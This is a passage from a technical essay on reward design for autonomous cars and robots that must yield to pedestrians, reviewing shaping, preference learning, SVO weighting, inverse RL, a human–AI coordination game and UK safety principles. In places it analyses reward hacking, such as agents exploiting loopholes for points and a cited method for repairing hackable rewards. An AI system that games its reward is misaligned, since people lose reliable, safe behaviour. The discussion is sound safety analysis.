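where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose a designer wants to encourage slowing near pedestrians. A point for every time the car brakes would teach it to brake, speed up and brake again. If $\Phi$ is instead 1 when the car is slow near a person and 0 otherwise, then, ignoring the discount, the car gains a point when it slows and loses it again when it speeds up. Repeating the manoeuvre earns nothing, and the best policy stays the same as without the hint.

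For the same reason, this kind of shaping cannot fix a reward that favors rude driving. If the best policy under the original reward is to drive past a waiting woman, it remains the best policy however many shaping rewards the designer adds.

Politeness also makes it hard to follow the usual advice to reward what the car should achieve and not how it should achieve it. Pedestrians notice a car's braking and respond to it, so slowing early is partly a means of getting everyone across and partly considerate in itself. The designer has to decide which part belongs in the true reward.

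### Comparing drives in pairs

People find it hard to say how many points to deduct for a jolt, but they can often say which of two drives was better. A designer can collect pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as waiting for an old man versus creeping towards him, and check that the reward scores the better drive higher. The check needs no training. If anybody had wanted to use the Leeds driver's reward in a car, it would have exposed most of the reward's faults.

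A failed comparison does not show how serious the fault is, though, and a reward that passes may still fail on a pair nobody thought to test. The method also depends on people agreeing which behavior is better, which is harder for questions such as how long a car should wait for a hesitant pedestrian.

The comparisons can also correct a flawed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains on a hand-written reward, collects people's preferences between drives, and uses them to adjust the formula. In test environments chosen because they are prone to reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone. The method needs fewer judgements from people because it keeps whatever the designer got right.

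Such comparisons are still needed when an AI model writes the reward formula. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses AI agents to write driving rewards and evaluates them by how often the trained car succeeds at its task. If success means arriving without a crash, a reward can get a perfect score even if it trains the car to intimidate pedestrians.

### Setting hard limits

A hard limit on an outcome stops the car from accepting more of it in exchange for reward elsewhere. For example, the car maximises its reward only among actions that keep the chance of a collision below a fixed level. A safety shield enforces the limit by blocking any action the policy selects that would break it.

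Designers can also check a reward against such limits before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes software that searches a mathematical model of the car and its reward for violations of stated rules. One rule is that no other gain may make up for a loss of safety. If the reward breaks a rule, the software returns an example showing where. Passing the check guarantees only that the reward follows the rules in the modelled situations, so the guarantee is weakest for pedestrians, whose behaviour is hardest to model.

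Limits also have to be achievable, or the car freezes, as in the earlier example of 20 people near a crossing.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also argues against relying on fixed limits, because slamming on the brakes is uncomfortable but justified when there is an accident ahead. The paper adds that limits miss bad driving that breaks no rule, such as tailgating. Much of what people dislike in driving around pedestrians also breaks no rule.

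### Ranking the rules

A designer can rank objectives instead of giving each one a weight. In a strict ranking, the car compares its options on the most important objective and moves to the next one only to break a tie. If safety comes first, yielding second and progress third, no amount of saved time can outweigh a collision. A rulebook is a more flexible version that leaves some rules unranked against each other.

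Exact ties are rare, which is a serious problem for strict ranking. If a car can keep 2.01 m from the nearest person by waiting, or 2.00 m by moving off, strict ranking makes it wait to gain one centimetre of clearance, and it may wait indefinitely.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) treats small differences between actions as ties. Its network predicts a range of possible results for each action under each objective, instead of a single average. An action loses on an important objective only if its range is worse by more than a set tolerance. In CARLA, cars trained this way had fewer collisions and reached their destinations more often than cars trained with two comparable methods.

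The tolerance brings back some of the problem that ranking was supposed to remove. It sets how much safety the car may give up before progress stops counting, so it is a kind of exchange rate between the two. It also applies to rescaled predictions rather than metres or seconds, so a designer can't easily tell what it allows.

An earlier design used two networks, one trained for safety and one for speed. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the safety network decides unless the estimated value of its choice falls below a threshold, in which case the speed network takes over. If that description is accurate, the speed network takes control just when the safety network has no good option, so knowing only that a design puts "safety first" is little help in predicting what the car will do.

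### Searching for scenes where the reward fails

Designers usually revise a reward after the car does something bad. To find such failures earlier, He and Dragan had software choose the scenes that a designer examines. The software treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a final answer. It keeps a range of rewards that would explain the designer's choices so far, and looks for the new scene that would narrow that range most.

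A car penalised 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and one penalised 100,000 drive the same way on an empty road. When a man with a phone is standing at the kerb, the first car passes him and the second stops. A designer who sees that scene can tell which penalty is closer to what they meant, or that neither is.

He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. Each time the experts revised a reward, the software gave them a new scene. Rewards designed with the method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on random scenes or on the most crowded ones. The scenes it chose often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, and in others it narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any scoring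 rules.

The test included no pedestrians, and the other vehicles drove at constant speed. To find faults in yielding, the software would need simulated people who respond to the car, and it could propose only scenes that the simulator can produce. The designer also has to recognise bad driving on the screen, and someone watching from above might easily miss that the car slowed too late for a pedestrian at the kerb to tell it was stopping.

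## Putting social norms into the reward

A designer can correct a reward only after noticing what it leaves out, and social norms are easy to leave out because people follow them without being able to state them. Few drivers could say how close to the kerb a pedestrian must be for driving past to be rude. The answer also depends on the situation. A car can reasonably go first if it reaches a narrow street well before a pedestrian, but it is less reasonable to go ahead of a pedestrian who has already waited in the rain while six other cars passed.

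Recordings of real traffic mix norms with mistakes and habits, so they don't show which behavior is the norm. A driver who doesn't stop may be inconsiderate, may not have seen the pedestrian, or may be doing what everybody does on that street, and the car's path looks the same in each case.

Researchers have tried giving the pedestrian's outcome a weight in the car's reward, inferring a reward from what people do or prefer, and writing the norms as formulas.

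### Giving the pedestrian's outcome a weight

In a driving reward, social value orientation (SVO), an idea from psychology, is an angle, $\varphi$, that sets the weight of the pedestrian's outcome:

$$r=\cos\varphi\; r_{\text{car}}+\sin\varphi\; r_{\text{ped}}.$$

At 0° the car counts only its own reward, at 45° it counts both equally, and at 90° it counts only the pedestrian's. Suppose that yielding costs the car 3 s and saves the pedestrian 5 s. The car does better by yielding when

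$$5\sin\varphi>3\cos\varphi,\qquad \tan\varphi>0.6,\qquad \varphi>31^\circ.$$

In 2021, Crosato, Wei and colleagues trained nine simulated cars this way in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, with angles from 0° to 80° and one simulated pedestrian on a straight road. The car gained 30 points for reaching its goal, lost 30 for hitting the pedestrian, and earned more for driving faster. The pedestrian's part of the reward was her walking speed, counted only while she was crossing in front of the car.

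No car hit a pedestrian in its 100 test encounters. Below about 30°, the cars all behaved much alike and took the lane before the pedestrian could start. (The closeness to the 31° in the example is a coincidence, since it depends on how many points walking speed earns.) At higher angles, the cars yielded more and kept farther away. At 50°, the car kept changing its acceleration, the pedestrian hesitated too, and the two reached an impasse. The pedestrian could not predict what the car would do, which is worse for both than a car that firmly decides to go or to yield. Above 60°, the average trip became shorter again, presumably because a car that clearly gives way gets the pedestrian out of its path sooner.

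At high angles, the cars also slowed down for people who were only walking along the pavement. This may be because Crosato and colleagues had 90% of their simulated pedestrians cross during training, so treating everyone nearby as about to cross was usually correct.

A follow-up by Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, used a more careful simulated pedestrian that considers the gap and the car's braking before setting off. Cars trained only with this pedestrian became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°, because it waited whenever a car approached and the cars rarely learned that letting it cross earned points. The researchers avoided this by using a reckless pedestrian for the first half of the training. The resulting cars had no collisions in two sets of 1,000 test encounters, including one set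 in which the pedestrian ignored the car. This is decent evidence of safety in this simulator, but the study involved no real people.

A car's SVO angle is also a poor guide to how it will drive, because the training algorithm affects its behavior too. Crosato and colleagues trained cars at the same five angles with two common algorithms, SAC and PPO. *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Crosato, 2023) reports that the SAC cars stopped 30% earlier and stayed 1.5 m farther from the pedestrian, while the PPO cars accelerated 20% more smoothly.

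A subtler problem is that these rewards put the collision penalty in the car's own part, so a larger angle shrinks it along with the rest of that part. In the 2022 reward, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian falls from 100 points at 0° to only 17 at 80°, while the weight on her walking speed grows. As written, the reward penalizes hitting her least when the car is set to be most altruistic. This did no visible harm in the tests, but a designer should keep the collision penalty outside the weighting or count the injury as the pedestrian's loss.

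### What one angle cannot express

The SVO formula compares how much each side gains or loses, but norms often depend on other things, such as who has priority. Suppose a car with no traffic behind it approaches a zebra crossing where a woman is waiting. Stopping would delay the car by 3.3 s and save her only 2 s, because she could otherwise cross as soon as it had passed. The car yields only if its SVO angle exceeds 59°, yet in many countries it should yield regardless of the delays, because she has priority at the crossing. A car set to 60° would yield to her, but it would also stop in the middle of an ordinary street to save a pedestrian 2 s, which the drivers behind will find inconsiderate.

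Turn-taking is another difficulty, because the formula doesn't account for who has already waited. If people arrive at a crossing one after another, the car makes the same comparison for each of them and reaches the same answer. A car at 45° lets the next person go whenever she would save more time than the car would lose. It may still be there when the twentieth arrives, although by then most people would think it was the car's turn.

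A designer can make the angle depend on the place, who arrived first and how long each side has waited. This may work well, but somebody still has to write the norm into the rule that chooses the angle.

The angle can also be measured instead of chosen. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates the SVO of nearby drivers from how they move and uses it to predict where they will go next. The method treats each vehicle as an optimal planner, so it would rate a driver as selfish even if he failed to yield because the sun was in his eyes.

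### Inferring the reward from what people do

That method is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The usual version assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a)\propto e^{Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after action $a$. If a driver yields in 90% of encounters, yielding must be worth $\ln 9$, or 2.2 points, more than driving on. One driver may see everybody and decide not to stop for one person in ten. Another may mean to stop for everyone but overlook one person in ten. Both get the same 2.2 points, and a car trained on that reward will drive on whenever it can gain more than 2.2 points by doing so, even if its own sensors never overlook anybody.

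Inverse reinforcement learning can even exaggerate a bad habit. If only 40% of drivers yield at a crossing, a car that imitates them directly will yield about 40% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assigns driving on a reward 0.4 points higher than yielding, so a car that always takes the higher-scoring action will never yield.

A recovered reward can express only what the researchers choose to describe. *Identifying the Automated Vehicle's Driving Policy in the Vicinity of Pedestrians* (Orfanou, Toettel and colleagues, 2022) used encounters between a simulated car and a person in a virtual-reality headset. It sorted every moment into one of 12 states, defined by two levels of car speed, two levels of difference in speed and three of distance. A car 5 m from a person and one 11 m away fall into the same state. Unsurprisingly, the recovered reward favoured driving slowly and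 staying far from the pedestrian. It could not have included a norm about priority, however well the drivers had observed one, because the states don't record who arrived first or whether there is a marked crossing.

Even with a perfect description, many rewards explain the same behaviour. An ideal driver acts the same way if the reward is multiplied by ten, or if shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged is added. The way people plan adds to the ambiguity. A driver who always brakes late may not care about pedestrians, or may care but think only two seconds ahead. A car that plans ten seconds ahead will still brake late if given the first driver's reward, but will brake early if given the second's, because its plan extends far enough to include the benefit.

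In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for pedestrians. They had 52 people steer a figure across simulated roads within 30 s. Their model combines several planners that share one reward but add it up over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and another network sets each planner's weight in each situation. On road layouts not in its training data, the model predicted 64.7% of people's moves, with five options each time, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, which assumes that people plan ahead without limit.

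Kim and colleagues recovered a reward consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement probably came from a better description of how people plan rather than a different account of what they want. The game gave players points for progress and for finishing early, and deducted points for collisions. Players had no reason to be courteous to a driver, so even a method that recovered their goals perfectly would not find courtesy among them.

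### Asking people which drive was better

Preference comparisons avoid some of these problems, because people can prefer driving that nobody on their street practises. Besides checking a hand-written reward, such comparisons can supply the reward itself. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes this for the ethics of driving, using the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. If two drives have total rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model assumes that people prefer A with probability

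$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

A program shows people many pairs and adjusts the reward until these probabilities match their choices.

The formula bases a behaviour's reward on how many judges prefer it, not on how much it matters to them. If 90% of judges prefer a car that waits for an old man to one that creeps towards him, waiting is worth 2.2 points. If 99% prefer a trip that is ten seconds shorter when nothing else differs, saving ten seconds is worth 4.6 points. The trained car will therefore creep towards the old man whenever that saves ten seconds.

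The direct remedy is to include pairs in which the car saves ten seconds by creeping, so that people have to weigh the creeping against the time saved. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that the method depends critically on which pairs people compare. Another remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one drive over the other, which *SPLC* (2026) mentions for robots in crowds.

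Human judgements are expensive and inconsistent, so some researchers now generate the comparisons automatically. *SPLC* produces its labels from fixed criteria. The survey describes VL-DPO, which produces the pairs using a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text). This saves a lot of work, but the car then learns the standard of good manners built into the criteria or the model, and somebody has to check that standard against human judgements.

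Human annotators also make mistakes. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, compared an automatic scoring method with a human annotator on recordings from an Audi test car. The two differed moderately, and the automatic method flagged some unsafe moments that the annotator had missed. One of its rules makes the scoring more cautious when a pedestrian has just disappeared from view, for example behind a van. Someone scoring hours of video can easily overlook such a disappearance.

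### Writing a yielding rule for a robot

The rule about disappearing pedestrians is a small written norm. The yielding penalty that Wang and colleagues gave their simulated driver at a zebra crossing is another, with the loopholes already described. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, also wrote yielding into the reward for a small indoor robot, because they did not want to leave it to chance.

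The rule applies when anyone is within 1.5 m of the robot and inside a 90° sector in front of it. If the nearest such person is at distance $d$, the urgency is $u=(1.5-d)/1.5$. At each step, the robot gains $0.1u$ if it is nearly still and loses $0.1uv$ if it is moving at speed $v$. The reward also separates collisions by responsibility, as people do but an ordinary collision penalty can't. A robot that keeps moving into someone it should have yielded to loses 50 points, while one that has stopped when a person walks into it loses 3.5.

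The researchers wanted the robot to yield to people who cross its path, but the reward formula contains only distance and direction, so it also rewards the robot for stopping for somebody who is walking away. A robot standing 0.75 m in front of a person who isn't moving gains 0.05 points per step and loses 0.02 for the passing time, a net gain of about 0.2 points a second for as long as the person stays there. A version for cars would likewise reward a car for standing close in front of a pedestrian who isn't moving. Vaglio and colleagues also introduced a Yielding Score, which measures how well the robot has learned the behaviour they specified, not whether people find that behaviour polite.

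### The Tsinghua game

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to state norms explicitly. The team at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 96 adults play a simple computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that crossed at right angles. Players could only speed up or slow down, and each encounter lasted about six seconds. Players never knew who their partner was, and in a third of their rounds it was a program. People played each other in 3,456 rounds.

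Each player starts a round with 50 points and loses 16.7 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 points are gone. Whoever gets through first gains another 50. If they collide, a penalty replaces their points, −100 for the car and −150 for the pedestrian. The pair therefore does best by settling quickly who goes first and changing speed as little as possible.

Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the pair's combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. In the best encounters, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the middling ones, both accelerated before one gave way, and in the collisions neither gave way. This comparison led them to three principles, which they call outcome predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness.

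**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early how the encounter will end. A neural network trained on the games looks at the last second of movement and estimates the probability $p_i$ of each result: pedestrian first, car first or collision. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy is 1.58 when the three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative entropy $H$, which usually stayed below 5.27 in good encounters. If time is in seconds, an encounter whose three outcomes stay equally likely reaches that limit after 3.3 s. Predictability is not enough, because entropy also falls to zero when a collision is certain, and a car that always forces its way through is very predictable.

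**Value alignment** means that one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. The researchers estimate each player's SVO from their movement:

$$\theta=\arctan\frac{r_o}{r_s},\qquad r_s=e^{\alpha s_s/t}\,e^{\alpha v_s-v_{\text{mean}}},\qquad r_o=e^{\alpha s_o/t}.$$

Here $s_s$ and $s_o$ are the distances that the player and the other party have covered in time $t$, $v_s$ is the player's current speed, $v_{\text{mean}}$ is the average speed in the games, and $\alpha$ puts pedestrians and cars on the same scale. A slow player gets a large angle and counts as altruistic. In good encounters the two angles quickly added up to about 90°, but in collisions the sum stayed below 90° because both players were hurrying.

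Crosato and colleagues used the angle to specify a car's priorities, whereas Yang and colleagues use it to describe how fast someone is moving. Their use can mislead, because an old man walking with a stick counts as generous just for being slow. If the car and the pedestrian have covered matching distances and both are moving at the average speed, each gets 45°. These add up to the perfect score of 90°, even though neither is giving way and they may be about to collide.

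**Advantage awareness** means that the player in the stronger position goes first. A player can have the advantage by being nearer or faster at the start, or by having less to lose. In this game, the car loses 50 points less in a collision. Yang and colleagues describe this principle in written advice and give no formula for it.

### Language models with and without the principles

The researchers first tested whether five small, fast language models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) already coordinate well with people. Each model took over from one player for two seconds at 6,924 moments in the recorded games, while the other player continued as recorded. Given only the rules and the situation, four of the five models made a collision more likely than the human players had. GPT-5.4-Mini made it less likely, but mostly by letting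 the other player go first. Asking the models to predict the other player's intention hardly helped.

With the three principles in the prompt, no model was more likely to collide than the human players. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama became safer than people without going first less often. However, this prompt also included the current entropy and both angles, which the other prompts left out. The network that calculated the entropy also estimated the collision probability that the researchers used to judge the models, so this prompt gave the models a hint of that network's assessment of the game.

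Language models are too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions, a process called distillation. Another 24 people then played against these networks, 18 rounds with each version. The table sets the average combined score of two people playing each other at 100. The other values are calculated from the percentages Yang and colleagues report.

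| Who plays with the person | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Copy of DeepSeek with the rules only | about 36 |
| Copy told to predict the other player's intention | 95 |
| Another person | 100 |
| Copy told to fear collisions | 128 |
| Copy given the three principles | 143 |

The study's main result is a 43% gain over human pairs. Most of that gain doesn't require the principles, since a plain instruction to fear collisions already gained 28%. The principles do seem to add something, because the version without them drove timidly in the earlier test and seldom went first. The fair measure of their contribution is the 12% gain over that version.

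The 43% gain is in game points, so it doesn't mean that the encounters were 43% safer or more considerate. The individual scores that Yang and colleagues list average about 41 points per person in games between people, or 83 per pair, so a 43% gain is about 36 points per pair. A pair loses 250 points in a collision and might earn 120 in a smooth encounter, so avoiding one collision in every ten encounters would produce the entire gain. Human pairs are easy to beat on this measure because people crash far more often when they risk only points than when they risk injury.

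More encouragingly, people who played with the principled version averaged 68 points, more than with any other version and more than the program earned. Roughly three-quarters of the gain went to the person, so the program did not succeed by bullying its partners.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to copy the human players, but none performed as well as the principled version. The network trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on mediocre ones. Its training data contained no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Training a car only on examples of courteous driving could cause the same problem.

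### The principles as reward terms

A prompt is not a reward function, so the researchers also trained two agents with reinforcement learning. One learned from the task alone: its score, its progress, the cost of changing speed and the estimated risk of a collision. The other had three extra terms,

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.010\,\frac{\Delta W}{100}-0.010\,\max(0,\,H-5.27)-0.020\,\frac{|S-90|}{90},$$

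where $\Delta W$ is the change in the points that both players together can expect, $H$ is the cumulative entropy and $S$ is the sum of the two angles in degrees.

Each point in the game is worth 0.02 in this reward, so getting through first, which earns 50 points, adds 1.0. If $W$ rises by 100 points over an encounter, the first extra term adds only 0.01 in total. The term for the angles is much stronger. If the agent makes 20 decisions a second, as often as the simulation updates, a sum that is 45° off for five seconds cancels the whole bonus for going first. The second agent must therefore have learned about the other player's welfare mainly from the angles. Advantage awareness has no term of its own, although Yang and colleagues describe the agent as having all three principles.

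During training, the estimated probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The sum of the angles settled at 75° for the first and 90° for the second, while entropy stayed high for the first but fell to about 2.5 for the second. Two of these three measures are terms in the second agent's reward, so their improvement mostly shows that training worked. Entropy is a partial exception because its penalty stops at 5.27, so the further fall to 2.5 did not directly increase the agent's reward.

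The researchers also doubled the penalty for collision risk in the second agent's reward, from 0.015 to 0.030, so the lower collision risk is not independent evidence. At the levels where the first agent settled, the extra collision penalty is about two-thirds as large per step as the penalty on the angles. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the norms from that of the larger collision penalty. Training a third agent with the doubled penalty and no norm terms would have been easy and would have separated the two effects.

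The best evidence for the norm terms is a tournament in which ten policies played one another, with 1,000 games per pairing in each role. The second agent came first in both its own score and the combined score, just ahead of the copy of DeepSeek with the principles. The first agent also scored well, but its partners scored badly. Eight of the ten policies were copies of people or of DeepSeek, the same kinds of partner that both agents had met in training. The trials with people used only the distilled copies of DeepSeek and neither of these agents, so it remains untested whether people get on with a car trained on these reward terms.

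### Who should go first

Of these principles, designers should be most careful about copying advantage awareness. It made little difference when the models played against recorded people, but it mattered when two copies of the same policy met, because identical players need some difference between them to settle who goes first. The models of Chicken described earlier have the same problem and resolve it with random choice.

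Yang and colleagues broke the tie by telling the car that it may be more assertive and keep priority, and telling the pedestrian to be more conservative. They chose this rule because the pedestrian loses 150 points in a collision and the car loses 100. When human players played from an equal start, the car also went first more often. But the opposite rule, that the car gives way, would break the tie just as well. The tournament and the games with people show that a shared rule helps, but they can't show that this rule is the right one, because the scoring rewards any rule that both sides follow.

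On a street, a collision may kill the pedestrian and barely scratch the car, so a car that becomes more assertive the less it has to lose would be far more assertive there than in the game. It is sensible for a pedestrian to be careful around heavy vehicles, but that does not mean a car should take advantage of her caution, and at a zebra crossing in many countries the law requires the car to give way. A car following the advice from the game could learn to keep its speed because she will probably stop, which is the behaviour that give-way laws exist to prevent.

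The scoring also affects the other principles. Because players lose points for every change of speed, the best way to yield in the game is to hold a steady speed while the other player accelerates. A car that yielded this way at 30 km/h would rely on the pedestrian to run, but real pedestrians look for braking, and many wait until they see it.

A designer could keep a shared tie-breaker but make it depend on the location. The pedestrian would have priority at a marked crossing, and elsewhere whoever arrived first would go first. Researchers could test this in the same game by adding a zebra crossing, reversing the advice to the car and removing the penalty for braking. If the combined scores stayed as high, the gain would have come from having a rule that both sides know, and designers could choose the rule for other reasons, starting with the law.

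## Whose norms apply, and how people judge the result

The law is a sensible place to start, but people follow it more closely in some places than in others. Driving that fits the habits of one city may seem pushy or far too timid in another, and two people on the same street may disagree about which it is.

### Crossing on red in Strasbourg and Nagoya

Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three crossings with traffic lights in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. They analysed 5,445 individual crossings. People crossed against the red light 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya. Men did so more often than women (40.6% versus 25.7%).

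Road width may explain a little of this difference. One of the Nagoya roads had six lanes, while the widest in Strasbourg had four. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety*, a French questionnaire study, cites research in which people broke the rules less often on roads with more lanes. But the other three Nagoya roads had only one or two lanes, so width can't account for a twentyfold difference. The footage dates from 2011 to 2015 and covers only two cities, so designers should not treat the percentages as fixed national rates.

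A car with a green light in Nagoya can reasonably hold its speed past a group at the kerb. In Strasbourg it has to be ready for somebody to step out, and then for others to follow, because French pedestrians who crossed on red were about twice as likely as Japanese ones to be influenced by the people around them. (Some of those who seem to follow may only be using the same gap in the traffic.)

These figures describe pedestrians and don't measure how often drivers in either city stop at a crossing without lights. A company that needs that rate has to observe drivers and count how many yield. If it recorded 100 approaches at each of two crossings, it could easily tell a yielding rate of 40% from one of 60%, but not from one of 50%.

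One person's habits can also vary. In the interviews for *Red light violation and pedestrians’ modal salient beliefs*, people said friends were the most likely to approve of crossing on red and family the most likely to disapprove. Being in a hurry was the strongest reason to cross on red. The same person may therefore wait at the light with family but cross on red when late.

### People who need more from the car

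At the seven crossings in France and Japan, average walking speeds ranged from 0.96 to 1.15 m/s. The simulated pedestrian from Aalto walks at 1.2 m/s and crosses a 7 m road in 5.8 s. Crossing the same road takes 7.3 s at 0.96 m/s, and almost 12 s for somebody with a walking frame who manages 0.6 m/s. A car that moves off when the average pedestrian would be clear will start towards the person with the walking frame while she is in the middle of the road.

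Slowness is the easiest of these needs to model. Children also fall over, turn round for a dropped toy and misjudge gaps. A wheelchair user may depend on the dropped kerb, so a car that gives way but stops across it blocks the only route off the road. Most of the signals that show other pedestrians what a car is doing, such as early braking or a yielding light, are visual, so a blind pedestrian can't use them. She listens for the car instead, but a stopped electric car is nearly silent, so she may not know whether it is waiting or has gone.

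A way of driving that suits 95% of pedestrians but leaves the other 5% unable to cross can still get a very high average rating. Testers should therefore deliberately recruit people likely to be in that 5% and report their results separately.

Drivers and non-drivers also judge driving differently. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Most of the drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the 14 non-drivers in Leicester did, and some described drivers who try to get there first. Non-drivers in Norfolk said that a careful driver, among other things, brakes in plenty of time and doesn't intimidate pedestrians. Drivers in Leicester valued politeness, but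 not so much that it confuses people.

The groups were too small to show how common each view is in Britain. Still, a company that surveys its own passengers, or a panel made up mostly of drivers, should expect more positive answers than it would get from people who encounter its cars only as pedestrians.

### When custom and law disagree

Suppose the law requires drivers to stop for anyone waiting at a zebra crossing, but on one street only three in ten drivers do. A designer could have an automated car follow the local custom, follow the law, or meet a higher standard than either.

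The argument for following local custom is that people stay safe by predicting each other. Where hardly any drivers stop, pedestrians wait for a gap, and a car that does stop may confuse them or draw them out in front of a driver in the next lane who doesn't. Written rules can also conflict. In Bindley (2025), *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, gives the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A car shouldn't cross the double yellow line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and a human driver would go round. Ludwick also says that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

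The case for following the law is that this custom burdens pedestrians, who didn't create it. Drivers created it by not stopping, and pedestrians put up with it to avoid being run over. The law is at least public, and voters can change it. A fleet also has more influence than any one driver. If automated cars make up a tenth of the traffic and copy the custom, a pedestrian still has to let an average of 2.3 cars pass before one stops. If the automated cars always stop, the overall yielding rate rises to 37% and the average falls to 1.7.

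The argument for holding automated cars to a higher standard is that traffic law expects no more than an attentive human can manage. A car with sensors on every side doesn't get tired or look away from the road, so it can slow for the distracted man at the kerb even where the code doesn't require it. Some of the non-drivers in Norfolk thought that automated cars should not be measured against people at all, and drew a comparison with surgeons. The British government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets out three objections: nobody has defined the higher standard, it could delay cars that would already save lives, and an overcautious car may provoke aggressive driving from the humans around it.

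Custom is a good guide where any shared habit would do, such as where to stop on a narrow street or how to show that the car is waiting, but not for deciding who goes first when the law already gives pedestrians priority. Stopping well back from the crossing is a better way to address the danger from traffic in the next lane, because it lets the pedestrian and the other driver see each other. Holding automated cars to a higher standard than human drivers makes most sense for noticing people, since paying closer attention doesn't delay anyone.

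### What the rules ask for in 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that will make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under several of these principles, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably and make their intentions clear. They should also be considerate around pedestrians, and the draft specifically mentions children, older adults and disabled people. Finally, they should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group.

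Under the tenth principle, when a company compares its car with human drivers or uses data from them, those drivers should represent the places where the car will operate, and they should be sober, attentive and law-abiding. This nearly settles the argument about custom. A car that will operate in Britain should learn from drivers there, but not from the seven in ten who ignore the zebra crossing.

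The draft UN regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same standard. *Automated vehicles* quotes it as requiring a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...". According to UN News, manufacturers must also demonstrate compliance with traffic rules.

California drivers must give way to people in a crosswalk, but until recently police had nobody to fine when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and, according to Bindley, an operator apologised through the car's speaker. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that the state has since allowed police to cite the operators of such cars. Police still have to see the offence, and they can't cite driving that is lawful but frightening.

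### Turning "careful and competent" into a test

The British government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, mainly because small early fleets can't produce enough data. In a made-up example, human drivers injure a pedestrian once in a million miles. A company would then need about 3 million miles without an injury to show that its cars do better, which would take 20 cars driving 100 miles a day each about four years.

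The draft therefore relies on behaviour. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted driving examiners' framework, and *Automated vehicles* says they intend to use it first to approve commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This standard is concrete, but an examiner sees only a short sample of driving. If a car mishandles 5% of its encounters with pedestrians, it has about a 60% chance of getting through a drive with ten of them without a mistake.

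Some of the draft principles are easier to test than others. A program can check most traffic rules, such as whether the car entered a crossing while somebody was on it. Testing predictability requires people, and someone has to choose the pass mark. A tester could reuse the Leeds task, in which people judge from clips whether a car is stopping, and end each clip when the car is 20 m away. The clips should include cars that don't yield, because a car isn't predictable if people expect it to stop even when it won't.

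Drivers in the Leicester workshop suggested adding "considerate" to "careful and competent" as a third C. It is the hardest of the three to test because no distance or deceleration defines it, so a test has to include the opinions of the people affected by the driving.

### Putting ratings into the reward

In 2024, researchers at the University of Warwick published an experiment that fed such opinions back into a car's reward. They had 124 students play a pedestrian in a simple computer game, seen from above, in which a trained car crossed their path. The car's basic reward at each step was

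$$r=\frac{v}{v_{\max}}+\left(1-\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}}\right)+\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{2\pi}\right)-3,$$

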